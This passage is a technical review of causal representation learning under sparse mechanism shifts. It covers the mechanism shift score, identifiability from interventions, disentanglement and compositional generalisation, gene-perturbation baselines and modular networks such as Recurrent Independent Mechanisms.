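Perry and colleagues compare candidate graphs by their Mechanism Shift Score. For each pair of environments, the score counts the variables whose distribution given their supposed causes differs between the two:

$$\mathrm{MSS}(G) = \sum_{e<e'} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\big[\,P^{e}(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j^{G}) \neq P^{e'}(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j^{G})\,\big].$$

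They prefer the graph with the lowest score. The rain and umbrella example could have three environments: a dry season, a wet season, and a dry season with strong winds.

| Pair of environments | Changes if rain causes umbrellas | Changes if umbrellas cause rain |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and wet | 1 | 2 |
| Dry and windy | 1 | 2 |
| Wet and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The correct direction requires 4 changes and the wrong one requires 6. A single test across all three environments would favour neither, because it would find that both factors vary whichever direction is assumed.

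The true graph never has a higher score than its rivals, barring influences that happen to cancel. If a variable's mechanism changes, its distribution changes whichever other variables one takes as its causes, so a wrong graph can't hide a real change but can add false ones. However, a wrong graph may tie with the true one. Perry and colleagues therefore bound the probability of a tie. Suppose that $M$ graphs fit the conditional independences in the data, and that each mechanism differs between any two of $n$ environments with probability $\rho$. The true graph is then the only one with the lowest score with probability at least

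$$1 - M\,\big(1-\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}.$$

If there are three variables and each directly affects all the later ones, $M$ is 6. When $\rho$ is one half, 34 environments guarantee a 95 per cent chance of success. When $\rho$ is 0.1 or 0.9, the same guarantee takes 102. The guarantee therefore depends on a mix of changed and unchanged mechanisms rather than on sparsity itself, and this mix is unlikely when changes are very rare or very common.

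The simulations are consistent with this. With six variables and a perfect test for changes, the score recovered the whole graph given enough environments, while a standard method that pools the environments recovered only the conditional independences. With real statistical tests and 500 examples per environment, a flexible kernel-based test did well, and one that assumes linear relationships did noticeably worse.

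Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 cellular proteins in nine experimental environments. A single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the accepted network. The mismatches involved proteins that may affect each other in loops, or whose order is disputed. The result is encouraging, but the method started from the accepted network without its arrowheads, so it only had to find the directions that the conditional independences leave open.

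The guarantee allows hidden confounders only if they are constant within each environment. In the earlier food stamp example, the local economy varied between households in the same state, so the guarantee would not apply. Limited data can help, because tests on small samples miss slight changes, so the method can work as if the shift were sparse.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the variables

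Now suppose that the variables are hidden too. The learner sees images $x = f(z)$, where $z$ lists the positions of a robot and a ball along a line, and $f$ is the unknown process that turns positions into pixels. Say that the two positions are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then define

$$u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad u_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}.$$

These are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that converts $u$ back to $z$ and then applies $f$ produces the same images with the same frequencies. Therefore, no number of images is enough to determine whether the underlying variables are the positions of the robot and the ball or two mixtures of those positions.

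The true variables are identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them up to harmless relabelling. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone doesn't make them identifiable when $f$ can be any non-linear function. Causal relations add a further ambiguity. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues point out that the independent noise terms behind the causal variables would explain a single dataset as well as the variables themselves.

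A sparse change can break the tie. Suppose someone pushes the robot in every scene, raising its average position by 1. Only one of the two average positions changes, but the averages of $u_1$ and $u_2$ both change, by 0.71 each. Both averages also change under any other rotation of the two positions, except a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the variables or reverses their signs. A learner that prefers the fewest changes will therefore separate the robot from the ball. Bengio and colleagues' rotating encoder involved an ambiguity of this kind.

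Reizinger and colleagues argue that variation between environments makes several such problems solvable, including finding a causal graph, separating independent sources and recovering hidden causal variables.

### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Pairs of images of the same scene, before and after a change, make the tie easier to break. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that use such pairs. Locatello and colleagues (2020) and Ahuja and colleagues (2022) assume that only a few factors differ within each pair.

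Several factors can change at once. In the version by Locatello and colleagues, it is enough that each factor is sometimes the only one that changes in both of two randomly chosen pairs. One pair might differ in colour and size, and another in colour and position, which isolates colour. If colour and size always changed together, the pairs would not show that they are separate factors.

Brehmer and colleagues (2022) allow the factors to cause one another. If the robot rolls into the ball, both positions change, although the change started with the robot. They assume that both images come from the same causal model with the same noise values, except for a few that change at random. The changes to the noise are therefore sparse even if many factors change as a result.

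Pairs like these are hard to collect, because the second image has to show how the same scene would have looked if something had changed. A robot can photograph a table before and after it moves a cup, but a hospital can't observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a disease.

### Limiting the number of arrows

Lachapelle and colleagues need only a record of actions or environments. They introduced their principle in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) and later extended it to a much wider class of models. Their running example has a tree, a robot and a ball. The learner sees a video of the scene and a record $a$ of the commands sent to the robot's wheels. The model is

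$$x^t = f(z^t) + n^t, \qquad p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = \prod_i p\big(z_i^t \mid z^{<t}_{\mathrm{PA}^z_i},\, a^{<t}_{\mathrm{PA}^a_i}\big),$$

where $x^t$ is the image at time $t$, $z^t$ contains the hidden variables and $n^t$ is noise. Each hidden variable depends on a few earlier hidden variables and a few earlier actions, and a graph $G$ records which ones. The commands affect only the robot, for instance, and nothing moves the tree.

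The learner trains a variational autoencoder. This consists of an encoder, which estimates the hidden variables from an image, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. It solves

$$\max_{\hat f,\,\hat\mu,\,\gamma,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat G \sim \sigma(\gamma)}\,\mathrm{ELBO}(\hat f, \hat\mu, \hat G, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\hat G \sim \sigma(\gamma)}\lVert \hat G \rVert_0 \le \beta.$$

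The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed images. It depends on the decoder $\hat f$, the predicted averages $\hat\mu$ of the hidden variables, the learned graph $\hat G$ and the encoder's distribution $q$. The learner adjusts the probability of each possible arrow through $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits the expected number of arrows. Training starts with $\beta$ high enough to have no effect and gradually lowers it, so that the model doesn't settle on a sparse graph too early. Ideally $\beta$ equals the true number of arrows, but that number isn't known in advance.

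To see why the limit helps, let $v$ be the function that converts the learned variables into the true ones. If both models give the same distribution of images, then

$$\hat H = (Dv)^{\top} H,$$

where $Dv$ is the matrix of derivatives of $v$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the log-density of the hidden variables with respect to each variable and each action, and $\hat H$ is its learned counterpart. An action that affects only the robot has one non-zero entry in its column of $H$. If the robot's position depends on several learned variables, this entry spreads over several rows of $\hat H$, and the learned graph needs an extra arrow for each. A tight limit on the arrows rules this out.

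The theorem makes three main demands. The learned model must match the true distribution exactly, the actions must influence the hidden variables in sufficiently varied ways, and the learned graph must have no more arrows from actions than the true one. The learned graph is then the true graph up to relabelling, and the learned version of one variable can contain information about another only if every action that affects the first also affects the second. For the tree, the robot and the ball, this implies:

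| Actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| One action, which affects only the robot | One learned variable tracks the robot alone, but the other two may be mixtures |
| Three actions, each affecting a different object | Full separation |
| Three actions, each affecting a different pair of objects | Full separation |
| One action, which affects all three objects | No separation |

A similar theorem uses sparse dependence over time and doesn't need any actions. It guarantees full separation if each variable depends on its own past and no two variables affect each other. If the robot follows the ball and also bumps into it, each affects the other, so the learned variables may mix the two.

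The condition of varied influence is easy to violate. Suppose an action of strength $a$ moves one variable's average by $a$ and another's by $2a$, with normal noise of fixed variance. The action always moves the averages in the same direction, so the learner could treat that direction as a single variable. If the action moves the second average by $a^2$ instead, the direction depends on $a$, and the condition holds.

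Another of their examples shows how a preference for sparsity can mislead. Each of three hidden variables linearly influences all three over time, with symmetric strengths, and an action affects only one of them, which takes ten arrows in total. A suitable rotation gives three new variables that each depend only on their own past and the action, which takes six. A limit on the total number of arrows would therefore allow the wrong description. The theorem about time doesn't apply here, because linear influences of this kind aren't varied enough.

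Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the hidden variables don't affect one another within a single time step. This is reasonable for video with a high frame rate but less so for yearly survey data, where a cause and its effect often fall in the same year.

### How many interventions it takes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop that restriction and let the hidden variables have any causal graph without loops. The learner gets several datasets, each from a hard intervention on a single hidden variable. It is told how many hidden variables there are, but not which one each intervention targets. The function $f$ is the same in every dataset and loses no information.

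Three datasets are enough to learn two hidden variables: one with no intervention, one with an intervention on the first variable, and one with an intervention on the second. The original and altered mechanisms must not be fine-tuned to each other. For any number of variables, two different interventions on each are enough, so ten hidden variables would need 20 datasets. This requires knowing which two datasets target the same variable, as one might if an experimenter ran the same apparatus at two settings.

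Two interventions on the same variable help because the ratio of the two datasets' probability densities depends only on that variable. The density of an image is a product of one factor per mechanism and a term that depends on $f$. Only the target's factor differs between the datasets, so the rest cancels in the ratio. Suppose one intervention gives the robot's position a normal distribution with mean 0 and the other a mean of 1, both with variance 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is then the robot's position minus one half. A perfect classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart would therefore recover the robot's position without position labels.

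Soft interventions are generally not enough to identify the variables. Suppose the ball's position equals the robot's position plus independent noise, and each intervention changes only the distribution of the robot's position or of the noise. A learner could then describe every scene by the robot's position and the ball's distance from the robot, with no arrow between them. Each intervention would still change one mechanism, so the data would provide no evidence against this description. A hard intervention that places the ball independently of the robot would provide such evidence, because the distance would then depend on the robot's position.

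Even with ideal data, the learner can't label the variables, and it can recover each one only up to an invertible rescaling, so it might output the cube of a position instead of the position. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that more interventions of this kind can't remove this ambiguity. The learner therefore can't predict an intervention's outcome in metres, but rescaling doesn't affect a suitable measure of how strongly one variable influences another.

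They tested the two-variable result on 50 simulated systems, fitting a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of targets. The correct model usually gave the highest probability to held-out data, and only the correct model recovered the hidden variables. The observations had just two dimensions, far fewer than images have.

Recovering only the graph takes fewer interventions. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) shows that, under conditions on the graph, at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is needed, even when the learner doesn't know the number of hidden variables. Other researchers allow interventions on several variables at once, as Bing and colleagues (2023) do for linear $f$.

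A biologist might intervene twice on each of ten genes, but it is hard to think of 20 countries that each differ from a common baseline by one hard intervention.

### A sparse prior and social surveys

*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* analyses less tidy data and relies on Bayesian inference rather than a guarantee. Its hidden variables each take a few values, such as low, medium and high, and determine the average answers to survey questions in the same way everywhere. Any number of their mechanisms can change softly from one country to the next, but the prior probability that a mechanism changes in a given environment averages only 10 per cent.

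This prior was not enough to recover sparse changes reliably, because the model fitted small random differences between environments as many weak interventions. The researchers therefore required every intervention to exceed a minimum size, so their assumption is that *non-negligible* changes are sparse. For a yes-or-no variable with even odds, this minimum is roughly a change in probability from 50 to 71 per cent.

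They tested these choices on simulated data with three hidden variables and 12 environments, nine of which had a single intervention. The error in the first column is the average difference between the inferred and true intervention indicators, which are 1 for a changed mechanism and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Error in finding interventions | Error in linking variables to questions | Fit to the data (higher is better) |
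|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.26 | 8.5 | −13.3 |
| No minimum size | 0.55 | 10.5 | −12.0 |
| Every mechanism changes everywhere | Not applicable | 10.9 | −10.5 |

Dropping either assumption improved the fit but made the recovered structure worse. Choosing a model by fit alone would therefore have given the least accurate description. Even the full model did not identify the interventions well. Only 9 of the 36 combinations of variable and environment had an intervention, so predicting "no change" every time would have given an error of 0.25.

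The main application uses 37 questions from the World Values Survey, with 85,851 respondents, and treats each country as an environment. The researchers set the number of hidden variables to three and interpreted the results as economic hardship, demographics (mostly age and marital status) and cultural conservatism. Hardship and conservatism resemble the two axes of a well-known map of cultural differences between countries. In the learned causal model, hardship and demographics both influence conservatism.

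However, the model found the same three variables without the sparsity assumption. Sparsity mattered only for their causal order, which nobody can check against an experiment. The inferred changes were only mildly sparse, although many were small. In a second application, to political opinion in 12 combinations of US region and urbanicity, the model found little beyond a single left–right dimension.

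In a third application, the correct answer was partly known. The researchers changed each invented person's party loyalty or opinion on one of four issues, then had a large language model write survey responses for them. From 11 unlabelled datasets of 1,000 responses each, the method recovered five variables that roughly matched the five attributes the researchers had changed, but it mixed party loyalty into two of the other variables. The strongest causal link it found, from views on regulation to views on poverty, was also strong in the known part of the answer. The researchers had designed these interventions to be sparse, so the test shows how the method performs when the assumption holds.

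### From the right variables to good predictions

If a theorem's conditions all hold, it guarantees that a model that fits the training distribution perfectly has the right variables. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, a perfect fit requires a model and an encoder flexible enough to represent the truth, a large enough dataset, and an optimiser that finds the best solution overall. Real training meets these requirements only approximately, and the theorems don't limit how wrong the variables can be when the fit is slightly off.

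The encoder is a separate weakness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that every combination of values of the hidden variables has positive probability density, so unlimited data would cover them all. Real datasets are finite and leave gaps. If the robot's position has a normal distribution, a million training images will on average include fewer than one in which it is more than five standard deviations from its mean. When a new environment puts the robot six standard deviations away, two encoders that give the same positions for all million training images can give different positions for the new one, and even a correct causal model downstream can't repair a wrong position.

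The theorems also assume that $f$ stays the same. A new scanner or different lighting changes how the variables produce the image, so an encoder that recovered them perfectly before may fail. The learner could treat the lighting as another hidden variable, but only if it varied enough in the training data.

Rescaling is also a problem because the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors assumes a linear relationship between the target and its causes. If the learner recovers the cube of a cause instead of the cause itself, the relationship becomes nonlinear and the guarantee no longer applies.

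Even a perfect encoder would only give the learner the kind of named variables that Nastl and Hardt's models had from the start, and those models still predicted worse when restricted to the causal ones. Identifying the variables helps more with few-shot learning. If the learned variables mix the robot with the ball, a change in how the robot moves can alter several learned mechanisms instead of one, and much of the saving disappears.

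## Whether separated factors generalise better

A learner that found the right variables would have a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate tracks one factor, such as an object's size or colour. If it handled each factor separately, it might need to see only a small share of the possible combinations. For example, images that vary in five factors with ten values each have 100,000 possible combinations but only 50 individual factor values.

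Whether separating factors improves generalisation depends heavily on the kind of test. Suppose the training images show small and large objects in red and blue, but never a large blue one. A medium-sized object tests interpolation, a large blue object tests a new combination of familiar values, and an object bigger than any in training tests extrapolation.

### Drawing new combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained variational autoencoders to compress images and then redraw them. One of their two datasets contains simple figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They left different parts of it out of training:

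| Left out of training | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in one corner (1 of 243 coarse combinations) | New combination, very similar to training images | All models succeeded |
| All squares in the right half | New combination, with a whole pairing missing | All models failed |
| All figures in the right half | Extrapolation | All models failed |

Some of the autoencoders had an extra penalty to separate the coordinates, and the degree of separation varied widely between models. The degree of separation made no difference to which tests the models passed, but their failures looked different. When given a square on the right, models with mixed coordinates tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with better separated coordinates drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Coloured three-dimensional scenes gave the same pattern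 of successes and failures.

None of these autoencoders separated the factors perfectly, so Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors. The decoder still failed to generate images of the missing pairings, so having the right variables was not enough for generalisation, at least in image generation.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) convincingly explain this failure in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their network receives two coordinates and has to draw a single blurred spot there. The training spots form a square ring with an empty middle, but every horizontal and vertical coordinate occurs somewhere in the ring. When the network receives coordinates in the middle, it draws several spots that line up with the correct horizontal or vertical coordinate, because it overlays training images that share one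 coordinate with the input.

Liang and colleagues measured how separate the two coordinates remained in each layer and found that they became less separate in layers closer to the output image. A later layer can therefore mix the factors again, and training does not discourage this if mixing them fits the training images equally well. Networks did learn to draw spots in the middle when the architecture or specially chosen training images forced them to render each coordinate separately in pixels.

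### Reading factors from images

Most predictors have to go from an image to a few numbers, not the other way round. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested this direction with 17 methods and more than 2,000 models. Some of the methods learned separated factors without labels or from pairs of related images, and others were ordinary supervised networks, with or without pretraining. About 30 per cent of each dataset was available for training. The results on three of the four datasets were roughly as follows:

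| Dataset | Interpolation | New combinations | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms with a coloured object | Mostly successful | Mostly successful | Large drop |
| Computer-generated faces | Slight drop | Slight drop | Poor |
| Photographs of objects on a robotic arm | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |

Schott and colleagues suggest that the simulated rooms were easy because the floor, wall and object are nearly always in the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot.

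When a factor took a value outside the training range, the models predicted a value closer to the training average. For example, if the largest training object has size 5 and a test object has size 7, a typical prediction would be 5 or less. But when only one factor was outside its range, the models still predicted the others almost as well as before. So after a sparse change, even ordinary supervised networks, which had no causal assumption built in, lost accuracy mainly on the factor that changed.

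Models with better separated factors tended to do better (a correlation of 0.63), but as a group the methods designed to separate factors did worse on unfamiliar images than supervised networks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods because their encoders were frozen before the labels were used, while the supervised networks could adjust every layer to fit them.

Schott and colleagues also replaced the encoder's output with correctly separated factors, including for the test images. A predictor trained on these factors generalised almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. The predictor only had to match each coordinate to the right output, whereas the decoder with true factors had to draw a picture, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Correct variables help a lot if the step that follows them is simple. It is hard to get correct variables for unfamiliar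 images, however, and as Schott and colleagues point out, the identifiability theorems guarantee them only for the training distribution.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a new combination of factors badly because the encoder puts it in the wrong place in latent space, or because the decoder can't reconstruct it even from the right place. A bad reconstruction alone doesn't show which of these happened. *Lost in Latent Space*, by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, distinguishes the two failures, and the experiments above show that both happen.

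### How new a combination is

Studies of how models handle new combinations of factors used to disagree partly because they withheld different amounts from training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) grades tests by how much they withhold. Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and the test image shows a small blue cube. In an easy test, the training images include small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, but no small blue cubes. In a harder test, some of those pairs are missing too. A model that has merged size and shape into a single feature can pass the easy test, because it has seen small cubes, but not one that withholds small cubes.

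Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 supervised models on six datasets, holding the amount and variety of training data constant. No model could extrapolate properly on any dataset, but almost all were perfect on familiar combinations of factors. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with the number of factors a test image shared with its closest training image, which supports the suspicion that networks generalise mainly by similarity. An architecture that processes different factors separately improved accuracy by 23 per cent over their baselines, so the limit depends on the design.

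*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to unseen combinations of factors only if it represents each image as a sum of components, one per factor, at right angles to each other. CLIP and other large pretrained models partly have this structure, and those with more of it generalise better to new combinations. Separation of this kind may therefore be necessary for such generalisation but not sufficient. These models also acquired the structure from very large and varied training sets, not from an assumption about sparse change.

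Whether separated factors generalise better is still an open question when the factors interact, as when a shadow depends on both an object's shape and the lamp's position. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) treats this as the hard case and describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear.

### From a simulated robot to a real one

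Separated factors helped most clearly when the predictor had to ignore a change. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, simulated a million images of a robot finger and a cube that vary in seven factors: the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. They trained 1,080 autoencoders, half on single images and half on pairs that differed in exactly one factor. Only training on pairs led to high separation, and 29 per cent of the models trained this way scored above 99 per cent on a standard measure of it. Sparse changes therefore helped to separate the factors, as the theory predicts, but in a setting where the experimenters could guarantee that the changes were sparse.

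Dittadi and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained predictors on its output. The predictors had to estimate all the factors except the cube's colour, which was the factor that shifted:

| Seen by the encoder | Seen by the predictor | Test images | Did separation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight colours | Red only | The other seven colours | Yes |
| Eight colours | Every other colour in hue order | The colours in between (interpolation) | Yes |
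| Eight colours | Four colours with high hue values | Four with low hue values (extrapolation) | Yes |
| Eight colours | Eight colours | Four new colours | A little |
| Simulated images | Simulated images | Photographs of a real robot | Hardly at all |

The benefit in the first three rows was strong for predictors built from decision trees and mild for neural networks. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so if colour has its own coordinate, a tree can predict the cube's position without using it. This is the zero-shot benefit expected from Goyal and Bengio's proposal, but only for a change that the predictor should ignore. The extrapolation that Schott and colleagues' models failed at was harder, because the models had to estimate the factor that had moved out of range.

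In the last two rows, the encoder receives unfamiliar images, so factors separated in training may not stay separated in testing. Adding random noise to the training images, a simple form of data augmentation, helped in these cases and did more for transfer to a real robot than separating the factors did. With noise, models trained only on simulations could locate the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5 per cent along each axis.

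### Genes and cells

The factors in image datasets are chosen in advance. Experiments on cells are a harder test because the interventions are real and each usually targets one gene. Biologists switch a gene off or make it more active, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. The intervention is sparse, but it can affect many other genes.

Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, built the sparse-change assumption into a model of such data called sVAE+. It describes each cell by a list of hidden variables $z_i$, which are meant to represent the activity of biological processes. For each of $K$ perturbations $a$ and each hidden variable $i$, the model assumes

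$$\pi_i^a \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1, K), \qquad \gamma_i^a \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_i^a),$$

$$z_i \mid a \;\sim\; \gamma_i^a\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_i^a, 1) + (1-\gamma_i^a)\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The switch $\gamma_i^a$ determines whether the perturbation affects the variable, and $\mu_i^a$ is the size of the shift if it does. With 100 perturbations, the prior probability of a given switch being on is about 1 per cent on average. A neural network then converts the hidden variables into expected gene activity. The model is a Bayesian method related to that of Lachapelle and colleagues, which limits the number of arrows from actions to variables.

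Turning every switch on gives an older model, iVAE, in which each perturbation may shift every variable. Comparing sVAE+ with iVAE is therefore a fairly direct test of the sparsity assumption. In simulations where each perturbation shifted one to three of 15 variables, the average correlation between the recovered and true variables was 0.88 for sVAE+ and 0.47 for iVAE. Identifying which variables each perturbation had shifted was harder, and sVAE+ scored only 0.51 out of 1.

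Lopez and colleagues also tested the models on perturbations left out of training. They froze the encoder and decoder, then used cells with the new perturbation to re-estimate only the average shifts, without favouring sparse ones. This tests relearning, not zero-shot prediction. The next table gives results for simulations with ten hidden variables. "Recovery" is the correlation with the true variables, and "misfit" is the negative log-likelihood of the new cells, so lower is better.

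| Share of variables shifted by each perturbation | Recovery, iVAE | Recovery, sVAE+ | Misfit, iVAE | Misfit, sVAE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in training and testing | 0.53 | 0.83 | 319 | 309 |
| 50% in training and testing | 0.58 | 0.57 | 331 | 322 |
| 90% in training and testing | 0.60 | 0.59 | 333 | 323 |
| 20% in training, 50% in testing | 0.44 | 0.41 | 668 | 657 |

The sparse model recovered the variables better only when changes were sparse. When new perturbations shifted more variables at once, which produces new combinations, neither model recovered the variables well. Extrapolation also made recovery worse. In a five-variable simulation, sVAE+ had a recovery score of 0.92 when the shifts had the same typical size in training and testing, but 0.46 when they were 40 per cent larger in testing. This looks like the encoder problem again, since the frozen encoder had never received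 cells like these.

The misfit columns are harder to interpret. sVAE+ has about as large an advantage when perturbations shift 90 per cent of the variables as when they shift 20 per cent. This advantage can't come entirely from finding the right variables, because sVAE+ didn't find them any better than iVAE in the 90 per cent case. A better fit to new perturbations is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the causes.

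On real data, the main evidence available is a better fit to held-out data. In an experiment with 212 perturbations of a leukaemia cell line, Lopez and colleagues held out the 30 with the strongest effects. The misfit was 775.3 for sVAE+, 777.9 for iVAE and 776.3 for an ordinary autoencoder with nothing re-estimated. These gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs, but small in absolute terms. In a larger experiment, they held out each of eight biological pathways in turn, and sVAE+ fitted best in most cases. Sparsity seems to help a little with relearning.

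Lopez and colleagues caution that the sparsity assumption may not hold in measured data. A perturbation may directly affect only a few processes, but biologists often measure the cells hours or days later, when feedback has spread the effect to others. In the Lopez model, many perturbations shifted several hidden variables.

### Simple baselines for gene perturbations

Lopez and colleagues compared sVAE+ only with other autoencoders, but Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found that very simple rules are hard to beat on such data (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*). They tested seven deep models: GEARS, CPA and five "foundation models" pretrained on large collections of cells (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE).

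Their first task tested new combinations. In the same leukaemia cells, experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other pairs. The simple rule adds the two individual effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating gene A raises the log activity of a third gene by 1, and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this rule, which uses no data on pairs.

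Adding the effects of single perturbations works because a pair's effect rarely differs much from the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a clear difference in 5,035 of a possible 124,000 cases, where each case is one pair's effect on one gene. The additive rule cannot predict these differences, so a model that could would still have been useful. But none of the deep models predicted them better than a rule that always predicts no change from unperturbed cells.

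The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average over all training perturbations. A linear model consistently did best when its description of each perturbation came from a separate set of perturbation experiments, which used a different cell line in two of the three tests. Pretraining on large cell atlases helped much less. This fits the causal view that interventions carry information that passive observations lack, but it is not evidence for or against sparsity.

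The comparison doesn't test the sparse-change assumption, because none of the seven deep models uses it. CPA learns a separate representation of each perturbation but doesn't limit how many hidden variables it shifts, GEARS relies on a database of gene functions, and the others rely on pretraining. The additive rule doesn't assume sparsity either, since each perturbation may affect every gene. It assumes that the effect of one perturbation doesn't depend on the other, which is closer to the principle of independent mechanisms. Still, the results mean that a sparse model has to beat the additive rule to justify its added complexity, and Lopez and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

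Other studies have mostly produced similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep models. *Systema*, an evaluation framework, compares CPA, GEARS and scGPT with simple averages on ten datasets and finds that they perform similarly. In 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extended the comparison to a different task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus. The deep models it tests include CPA and biolord, which both try to separate factors, though not by assuming sparse changes.

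*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better on the measures used in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that the question is still open.

### A light tunnel with known causes

Nobody knows the true hidden variables in cells, but *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a physical apparatus whose hidden variables are known. Light from red, green and blue LEDs passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and sensors along the way record brightness and other quantities. The five hidden variables are the three LED settings and the two polariser angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The physics is simple, since the polarisers scale the brightness by a factor proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ plus a small constant. An ordinary supervised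 network can read all five variables from the images.

Gamella and colleagues tried three methods that have to find the causes without such labels. They also ran each method on simulated images of the same apparatus, which lack the noise of a real lamp and camera. A perfect score in the table is 1.

| Method | What it receives | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | One dataset without interventions and one for each intervened cause | Correlation 0.89 | Correlation 0.29 |
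| CITRIS | A time series, with a record of which cause the experimenters changed at each step | $R^2$ 0.12 | $R^2$ 0.09 |
| Multiview | Images and sensor readings that share some causes | Found the colours but not the angles | Found the colours but not the angles |

The sparse-change assumption can't have caused these failures. The experimenters made sure that each intervention in the data for the contrastive method and CITRIS targeted a single cause, and the multiview method doesn't use the assumption.

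The contrastive method failed on the real images because its implementation assumes that the same causes always produce exactly the same image. This is true in the simulator, but the real images vary because the lamp flickers and the camera is noisy. With real images, the method also returned a very different causal graph each time it ran.

The multiview failure is more surprising because one of the sensors reports each polariser's angle almost perfectly, so the method only had to learn which image feature matches that reading. The sensor's encoder learned the angles, but the image encoder didn't. A supervised network with the same architecture could learn them from the images, so the encoder had enough capacity and the failure came from the training objective.

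CITRIS did badly even on the simulated images, and Gamella and colleagues couldn't determine why. It had worked on several visually complex simulations before, but in the original work its developers selected models using a measure that requires knowing the true causes. Gamella and colleagues didn't use that measure because a real user wouldn't know the true causes.

This experiment tested only whether the methods could find the causes, which is easier than keeping track of them after a shift. The robot experiment by Dittadi and colleagues shows that a method can find the causes and still lose track of them. There, the changes were sparse and the learned factors were nearly perfect, but the encoder lost much of the benefit when the images changed. On this evidence, the learning methods and the encoders cause most of the failures with images. The cell experiments are the main exception, because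 feedback between processes may mean that the changes are no longer sparse by the time anyone measures them.

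## Networks divided into modules

In an ordinary network, most weights contribute to every prediction. When one mechanism changes, gradient descent therefore also alters weights that were already right, even if the network has found the right variables. To limit this relearning, several researchers have divided networks into modules. They hope that each module will come to represent one mechanism, so that when a mechanism changes, only its module has to be retrained.

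### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its state, as memory. In the usual designs, such as the LSTM, every part of the state can influence every other part at every step. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) point out in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* that this design poorly suits a world of separate processes. For such a network to model $k$ processes that never interact, a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its connections would have to be exactly zero (83 per cent for six processes).

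Their architecture, RIMs, has several modules, each with its own state and its own weights. Every step has four stages:

1. Each module compares its state with the elements of the current input, plus a "null" element made of zeros, and divides its attention among them.
2. The modules compete for the input. A fixed number of them, those with the least attention on the null element, become active.
3. Each active module updates its state using its own weights and the part of the input it attended to. The other modules keep their states unchanged.
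4. Each active module reads from the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones, through a second attention mechanism.

In the first stage, module $k$ with state $h_k$ receives

$$A_k = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_k W_k^q)(X W^e)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W^v,$$

where $X$ contains the input elements and the null element, the $W$ matrices are learned, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. If six modules put weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on the null element and four can be active, the first and last modules lose.

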